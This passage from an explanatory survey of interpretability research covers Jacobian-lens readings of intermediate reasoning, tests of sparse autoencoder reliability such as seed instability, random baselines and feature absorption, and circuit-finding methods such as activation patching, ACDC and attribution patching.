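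Researchers initially hoped that bigger dictionaries would eventually break a model down into all its features. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved substantially away from that long-term aim and towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, is a much older way to read a middle layer. It takes the residual stream partway through the model and applies the matrix that normally turns the final stream into logits, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well near the end of the network but often produces nonsense earlier on, because the model may represent a concept along one direction in layer 20 and a different one in the last layer.

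Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Imagine nudging one number in the stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and measuring how much each number in the final stream moves, at that position or a later one. A table of these rates of change for all pairs of numbers is called a Jacobian. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables,

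J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over a thousand prompts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h at layer ℓ, the researcher computes

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the model's output matrix, norm is the usual rescaling before it, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to produce it, now or later. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, would give the logit lens again.

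Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general effect from effects specific to one text. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British speaker discussing the Napoleonic Wars, where "enemy" makes "France" more likely. Suppose a nudge along the "enemy" direction raises the score of "France" by 2 in that prompt and leaves it unchanged in the other 999. If each prompt counts equally, the average increase is 0.002. A direction that makes "France" more likely in all kinds of text has a high average.

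Gurnee and colleagues could often see intermediate steps that the model never wrote down. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. At the final position, 21 rose to the top of the ranking about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the last layers. In their comparison, the tuned lens, which trains a separate linear map at each layer to match the model's final output, tended to skip the intermediate steps on problems like this one and show the answer.

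The J-lens is still an approximation, because it replaces all the remaining layers with one linear map, the same for every text. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse it mathematically as an average over the outputs the model might go on to produce. They find that the readings mostly reflect outputs expected soon, and only a few concepts at a time.

### Changing a step the model never wrote

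If the J-lens shows a real step in the model's reasoning, changing that step should change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it at middle layers.

At each layer, every token has a J-lens direction, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. The researchers exchanged the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the residual stream and left everything orthogonal to both unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

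The swap could also be changing the answer directly, if the "spider" direction already contains some "8". To check this, the researchers swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

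They also examined what happens when different questions need the same concept. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions different from those the J-lens assigns to the number words.

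Another test combined the J-lens with a form of probing. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting direction into a part made from J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens readings at their original values. Most of the direction this kind of probe found therefore had little effect on the answer.

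Gurnee and colleagues interpret these representations as a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscientific theory in which the brain makes a few items at a time available to many processes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the human workspace. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) agrees that the method finds something significant, but warns against reading too much into post hoc explanations. The swap results do not depend on the comparison with the brain.

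### Improving the lens

The J-lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether those layers contain nothing of the kind the lens is meant to detect or whether the method fails there.

The R-lens, a variant from later in 2026, changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network so that fewer errors build up. Its developers reported cleaner readings in early layers. But *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, compared the two lenses and found that their results were strongly correlated and that the R-lens was no better in early layers on the study's own task.

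In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. The original J-lens counts every position in a text equally, even those with very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these averages using learned weights. In practice, the learned weights mostly exclude the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also adopts the R-lens's change and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as an early result.

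### Present but unused, used but unseen

Like a probe, the J-lens can pick up information that the current task doesn't depend on. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every task. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked to name a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone looking only at the J-lens readings could not have told which tasks the change would affect.

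A model can also use information that the J-lens does not show. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same text, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines, so it must have been tracking their length in another form.

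## Tests of extracted features

If a language model has one definite set of features and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this prediction in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees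 apart.

In Pythia 160M, a small open model, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Latents without a counterpart often had a clear meaning. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others. The researchers concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not list the features the model really uses.

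The latents that fail to reappear seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with about 16,000 latents each. They compared only decoder directions and found that 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words. Deleting them hurt GPT-2's predictions far less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

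The unstable latents differed individually from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space, so they were not pure noise. To see how this could happen, the researchers made artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The plane can be divided up in many equally good ways, and latents for its 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowded regions are therefore enough to cause instability, but they may not cause all of it in GPT-2.

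More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An SAE with the original ReLU design had almost no unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. It may be better to train several SAEs and build a new one from the latents that recur across them. In this experiment, that made the dictionary more stable with almost no loss in reconstruction.

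SAEs can disagree in this way and still get similar scores on standard benchmarks. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. After training on 5 million tokens, only 2% of the latents met the same test for being shared, compared with 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. But even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens did almost as well as the one trained on 500 million at preserving the model's predictions and isolating known concepts in single latents.

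### Random networks and random dictionaries

Another check is to train SAEs on a model that has no learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on these randomized models, had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the latents were active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained models.

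SAE latents from a random network can score well on interpretability because the network still turns the word "dog" into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a "dog" latent in it. Replacing each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence reduced the scores almost to chance. The scores also failed to reflect a difference between trained and random models. In trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, whereas in random models they kept responding to one token or a few. A high interpretability score therefore shows that a latent follows some pattern in the text, but not that the model learned the pattern.

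Stability across seeds is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, some latents again got high interpretability scores, but few were stable.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

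| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This restriction is weaker than it looks, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random start can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to any other direction that training favours. When the researchers froze the decoder completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. The frozen version still scored 0.70 at finding known concepts, the same as an ordinary SAE at that sparsity, probably because some of its 73,728 latents were bound to match any given concept by chance. The concept test can't distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one, and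 the other tests can do so only when the randomisation is severe.

The same researchers also tested SAEs on synthetic data whose features were known. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, every design explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The test was hard because the number of active features was a fifth of the number of dimensions. But every feature was a direction, as the hypothesis behind SAEs assumes, so the failures were due to the SAEs themselves.

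### The latent that missed "short"

Sometimes an SAE finds the right direction but the latent fails to activate when it should. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B. One appeared to mean "starts with S". It activated on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short" and a linear probe detected its initial S. A latent for the word "short" itself activated instead.

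The sparsity penalty explains why. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for whatever else is special about "short", both of length one and at right angles. Suppose for simplicity that any other S word has the activation h = s, while "short" has h = s + t. The natural dictionary has one latent for s and one for t. Both are active on "short" with strength 1, for a total of 2.

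The SAE can do better by giving the second latent the direction (s + t)/√2 and using the encoder

f₁ = ReLU((s − t)·h)

f₂ = ReLU(√2 t·h)

For an ordinary S word, this gives f = (1, 0), as before. For "short", it gives (0, √2). The decoder then returns √2 × (s + t)/√2 = s + t, so the reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. Training a TopK SAE similarly favors this solution, because it uses one of the k active latents instead of two.

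Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It works because "short" always starts with S. If t could occur without s, the second latent would wrongly add s to the reconstruction. The researchers confirmed this with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorbed one when another occurred only alongside it.

The evidence from Gemma fits this account. The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the latent was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed its component along the probe's direction, ablating the latent made little difference.

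Absorption is worse than ordinary feature splitting because the exceptions it creates look arbitrary, and a latent's most active examples don't reveal them. Ordinary splitting gave the same family of SAEs separate latents for words starting with "l" and "L", but a researcher who notices both can combine them. A deception latent affected by absorption could fail to activate on exactly those kinds of deception that had their own latents. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which one latent clearly activates in place of the main one and the main one doesn't activate at all.

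These results are consistent with "starts with S" being a direction, since the probe found such a direction and the model used it. One proposed fix for absorption, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations. The smallest has no room for a "short" latent, so its "starts with S" latent has to stay active on "short". Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced this design and reported much less absorption, with somewhat worse reconstruction. But it was one of the designs that recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

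### Circles and curves

Some features fit poorly into any dictionary of single directions. The Jacobian lens could not show how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked line length, but *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) had already described a representation of line length in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers averaged the residual stream over tokens with the same number of characters since the last line break, for every count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. When the researchers replaced the activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line.

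A curve is a sensible compromise for storing numbers. On a straight line, 41 and 42 would be hard to tell apart, while giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. Although the counts lie on a curve, a linear probe could predict them with an R² of 0.985. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is a single direction.

The researchers' dictionary represented the curve with ten latents, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Together they reconstructed the curve well, but someone who looked at only one would see a detector for medium-length lines, not a counter. Gurnee and colleagues describe the extra pieces that a dictionary creates as a "complexity tax" on the explanation.

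In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find circular representations of days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

Suppose the activations for the seven days lie on a circle of radius one, so that two coordinates describe them all. An SAE's directions have length one and its strengths can't be negative, so for a perfect reconstruction the strengths must add up to at least 1, the length of the activation. Seven latents, one for each day, reach that minimum for every day. With latents along the coordinate axes instead, a day that lies between two axes takes two latents whose strengths add up to more than 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven separate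 latents over the two-coordinate description, and no single latent indicates that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how five SAE designs represent days, years, colours, temperatures and similar concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. A few latents could together span the space that contains a concept's curve, or each latent could cover its own stretch of the curve. The SAEs did a messy mixture of both and used many more latents than the curve had dimensions. To represent years, most SAEs used some latents for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade.

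Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several earlier complaints about SAEs. SAEs trained with different seeds may divide the same curve in different places, and steering with one latent may push the activation off the curve. The explanation is plausible for curved features, but it can't explain absorption or the failures on artificial data, where the true features were straight directions.

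It is also unclear how continuous the weekday circle is. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined activations at weekday names in ordinary web text. To separate the effect of the context from that of the day, it swapped in the other six days and subtracted the average over all seven. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together and did not move them into the gaps around the circle. Seven latents may then be a fair description of which days occur, although they leave out the order. Bhalla and colleagues changed Llama's output smoothly by moving activations from one day towards the next, so the model can respond to points between days even if ordinary text rarely produces them. Character counts are a clearer example of a curve, because real text produces values across the whole range.

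Curves like these are counterexamples to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. They are consistent with the broader claim that models have features, because they are structured, occupy few dimensions and affect what the model does.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful, so researchers have compared SAEs with simpler tools on practical tasks. SAEBench (2025), a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, has eight tests, including reconstruction, interpretability, absorption, removing a misleading cue from a classifier, and making a model forget a subject. Among more than 200 SAEs, those that scored better on the usual training measures did not reliably do better on the practical tests.

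Other studies compared SAEs with different methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 classification datasets, using either raw activations or SAE latents. They included conditions in which latents might help, such as few examples, wrong labels or a change in the type of text. Latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. AxBench (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested how well methods detect and steer concepts in Gemma 2 models. Taking the difference between average activations worked better than SAEs for detection, and writing an instruction in the prompt worked better for steering.

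In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on types of jailbreak absent from its training data. Probes that used a few SAE latents did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAE must have lost some of the relevant information. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team then gave SAEs a lower priority.

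A linear probe could find harmful intent in this model, so the model evidently represented it approximately as a direction, but the dictionary didn't isolate it well. The probe had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples of exactly this concept.

### Replies in defence of SAEs

Some of the poor steering results may come from choosing the wrong latents. When Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) chose latents by their effect on the output rather than by the text that activates them, steering worked two to three times as well and became competitive with methods that use labelled data. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* is a later reply to AxBench.

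Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs on different grounds. They accept that SAEs are often a poor choice for detecting or steering concepts researchers can already name, but argue that SAEs are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers can use SAEs to form a hypothesis about what distinguishes headlines that attract many readers from those that don't, then test it on new headlines.

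Many of the failures matter less for this purpose. An SAE that misses a third of the interesting patterns can still suggest some good ones, and an absorbed latent can still point to a concept that researchers then train a probe to detect. The latent needs to be a real unit of the language model if the aim is to explain the model, but not if the aim is to find patterns in the headlines.

SAEs can also turn up unexpected candidates for that purpose. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tended to activate together or exclude one another. The method recovered the known structures for temperature and colour, and also found one the researchers hadn't been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. But they warn that this grouping is unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things, and they regard it as a workaround until there are tools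 for finding curves directly.

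## Finding circuits by intervention

Most researchers who study circuits build them from a transformer's attention heads and MLPs instead of waiting for better dictionaries of features. They find out which heads and MLPs matter by changing their activations in a trained model.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers pick a behaviour, collect prompts that produce it, and choose a score for how strongly it appears. They decide which parts of the model to treat as units. Then they repeatedly intervene on those units, discard the ones that make little difference, and try to work out what the rest do.

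### Ablation

Ablation is the simplest intervention, but setting a head's output to zero can make the head look more important to the task than it is. Suppose one number in the output always lies between 9 and 11, and later layers depend on it being about 10. Setting it to 0 disrupts those layers even if the variation between 9 and 11 is irrelevant to the task. Mean ablation instead sets the number to its average, about 10, which removes the variation but keeps the value that later layers depend on.

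Both kinds of ablation are unspecific. If ablating a head stops a model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the head may represent the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that a place name should come next.

### Activation patching

With activation patching, researchers can choose which of these things to change. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

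1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

Let the score be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and that patching one head raises the corrupted run to 2. The head then restores

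(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

or 75% of the difference. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so a head that represents only those facts has much the same activation in both runs, and patching it restores almost nothing.

The percentages for different heads don't have to add up to 100. If an early head passes the landmark's identity on to a later one, patching either of them could restore most of the score.

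Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how far the score falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions can give very different results. Suppose the answer requires both heads A and B. Restoring A in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A in the clean run breaks the answer. If either head is enough on its own, restoring A repairs the answer, while corrupting A does no harm because B still works. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss important heads.

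Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to score patches by logit difference rather than probability, because adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also recommend checking the individual logits, because logit differences can mislead. In the corrupted run the model strongly favours "Rome", so a patch that only damages the model will lower that logit and look like a partial repair.

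### Path patching

Patching a head affects everything that comes after it. If head A matters, it may write to the output directly, or it may only supply information to head B. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate these cases. To test whether A affects the answer through B's query, for example, they would:

1. Save the activations from the original prompt and from a second prompt that lacks the relevant information.
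2. Run the original prompt with A's output taken from the second prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs, and record the query that B would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only B's query with the recorded one and letting everything after B respond normally.

If the score falls in the last run, A affects it through B's query. Freezing the other heads rules out routes through them, but A can still influence B through MLPs.

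### The induction head, step by step

Induction heads show why the connections in a circuit matter as much as its components. Given the sequence A B C A B, a single attention layer has trouble predicting C. At the second B, a head's query could match the key of the first B, but copying from that position would produce another B. The head needs to attend one position later, to C, but C's own embedding doesn't indicate that B came before it.

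The induction head therefore computes its query from the current token but its keys from the preceding tokens, which an earlier head has copied into each position. Suppose that a match between query and key scores 6 and anything else scores 0. At the final B, the query is "B":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Key (the token before) | none | A | B | C | A |
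| Match with query "B" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.990 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Value (the token itself) | A | B | C | A | B |

The weight on position 3 is e⁶/(e⁶ + 4), or about 0.99, so the head's output is almost entirely "C", which raises the logit of "C". At position 4, the query "A" matches the key at position 2, and the same head copies "B".

In a paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues found that when there is no earlier match, induction heads attend to the start of the text and do nothing. They also examined the weights of a two-layer model, where the induction heads stood out from the other heads both in matching identical tokens and in copying the tokens they attended to, as this account predicts.

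In a rarer version of the induction circuit, the earlier head changes the later head's query instead of its keys. The tutorial *Induction heads—illustrated* describes how the earlier head can copy the position of the first B to the second B, so that the later head can attend to the position after the first B. This version seems to form less easily, because the model has to do arithmetic on positions. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but that it still uses earlier context to find the right token.

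### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang and colleagues studied a more complicated behaviour in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

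In principle, the model could find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The researchers looked for a mechanism like this by starting at the output and working backwards. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those, and so on. For the second prompt, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

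| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy the first "John" into the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass this signal to the end of the sentence, which turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
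| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

The researchers tested these roles separately. To check that name movers copy names in general, they calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

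They also tested what the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass on. It could be the repeated name or its position, so they patched in outputs from sentences in which one or both were changed. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 if the name is random. The position mattered more than the name. The induction heads in this circuit therefore help to locate the first "John", which is different from their usual job of predicting the next token. Someone who identified a head only by its behaviour on repeated sequences would get its role here wrong.

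When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with an average over sentences with unrelated names, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the original difference. They also used the circuit to predict that if the model depends on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result fits their account.

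The account leaves out the MLPs, which the researchers never ablated in their main experiments. In separate tests, the model still did well when they removed any single MLP after the first layer, but could not do the task when they removed all of those MLPs. The 87% is therefore the share that these heads recover with all the MLPs still working.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They had expected the model to fail, because these seemed to be the most important heads in the circuit. Backup heads had started writing the right name in their place, and the negative name movers had become less negative. Four of the eight backup heads behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the rest had various attention patterns, some paying more attention to "John".

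The researchers suspected that dropout was responsible but did not test this. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it could favour models that still work when a part is missing.

Backup behaviour makes ablations harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on the "Hydra effect" (McGrath and colleagues, 2023), in which later components made up for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and the others compensate for 1.4, ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.6. A drop of that size is usually still noticeable, but the drop can be much smaller, as with the name movers. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head does little in the intact model.

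### Deleting connections automatically

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time in GPT-2 small and kept only the clear effects on the logit difference, they found just one of the three name movers. Finding the full circuit had required path patching and extensive manual inspection.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the model as a graph with heads and MLPs as nodes. Because every part reads from the residual stream, each node has an edge to every later one, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it swaps in the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model. If the increase is below a chosen threshold,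 ACDC deletes the edge before testing the next one.

One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five component types in the known circuit.

ACDC tends to miss heads that reduce the score, like the negative name movers. Its results also depend on the score, the threshold and the corrupted prompts. They can depend on the order in which it tests edges too, because each deletion changes the network for the next test. If two heads are interchangeable, for example, ACDC can delete the connections of the one it tests first and will then have to keep the other's.

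### Estimating the effects with gradients

Testing connections one at a time takes a lot of compute in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated in *AtP* (2024) that patching every neuron at every position in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, would take 2.7 billion runs for a single 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces each of these experiments with an estimate:

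change in score ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the score rises as the activation increases in the clean run. If an activation is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change in the score is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1. One backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradients for all activations.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges and kept those with the largest estimated effects. The method matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. But in the one small model where they compared the estimates with real patching, agreement was weak (R² = 0.27). The ranking can evidently be useful even when the individual estimates are poor.

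The formula is inaccurate when the gradient in the clean run is far from the average gradient between the two runs. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the weight on one of them is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is its advantage in match score. If x is 5 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, the weight falls from 0.99 to 0.27, a change of −0.72. But the curve is almost flat at x = 5, with a gradient of 0.0066, so the estimated change is only −6 × 0.0066 = −0.04.

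Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean value. With five evenly spaced points, x = 0.2, 1.4, 2.6, 3.8 and 5, the average gradient is about 0.10 and the estimate becomes −0.60. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used this idea to score edges, but blended the token embeddings of the two prompts instead of a single activation. Five steps were enough in practice.

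| Method | Passes through GPT-2 small for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|
| Patching every edge separately | About 32,500 |
| ACDC | One for each edge it tests, so up to about 32,500 |
| Attribution patching on edges | Two forward and one backward |
| The same with integrated gradients | About five times as many |

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks by corrupting every edge outside a proposed circuit and measuring how much of the score remained. Integrated gradients matched or beat plain attribution patching. One of the biggest improvements was on subject–verb agreement, where circuits from plain attribution patching were useless until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. On the task with Mary and John, however, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% when scored by logit difference, while circuits based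 on real patching quickly passed 80%.

Kramár and colleagues fixed the flat-gradient problem differently, by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for what comes after. They also addressed the errors that arise when a component's effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the score by 10 through one route and lowers it by 9 through another, its true effect is 1, but overestimating the second figure by 10% would reduce the estimate to 0.1. To avoid this, they repeated the backward pass with a different layer's contribution to the gradient switched off each time. They recommended using the estimates as a filter and then patching the highest-ranked components to measure their actual effects. This removes false positives but can't recover an important component that the filter ranked too low.

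Other methods, such as Edge Pruning, use gradient descent to learn which edges a model can do without. Barez and colleagues note that these methods usually find smaller circuits, but that the results depend on random choices and training settings.

### Circuits in larger models

Later work applied these methods to newer models and more varied behaviour. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions where a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, changes the model's choice. It covers models including Gemma 2 2B, a Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It describes "reader" heads, which attend to the suggested letter, and "writer" heads, which affect the answer while mostly attending elsewhere. The researchers tested these heads by replacing the heads' outputs at the answer position with those from a run without the cue.

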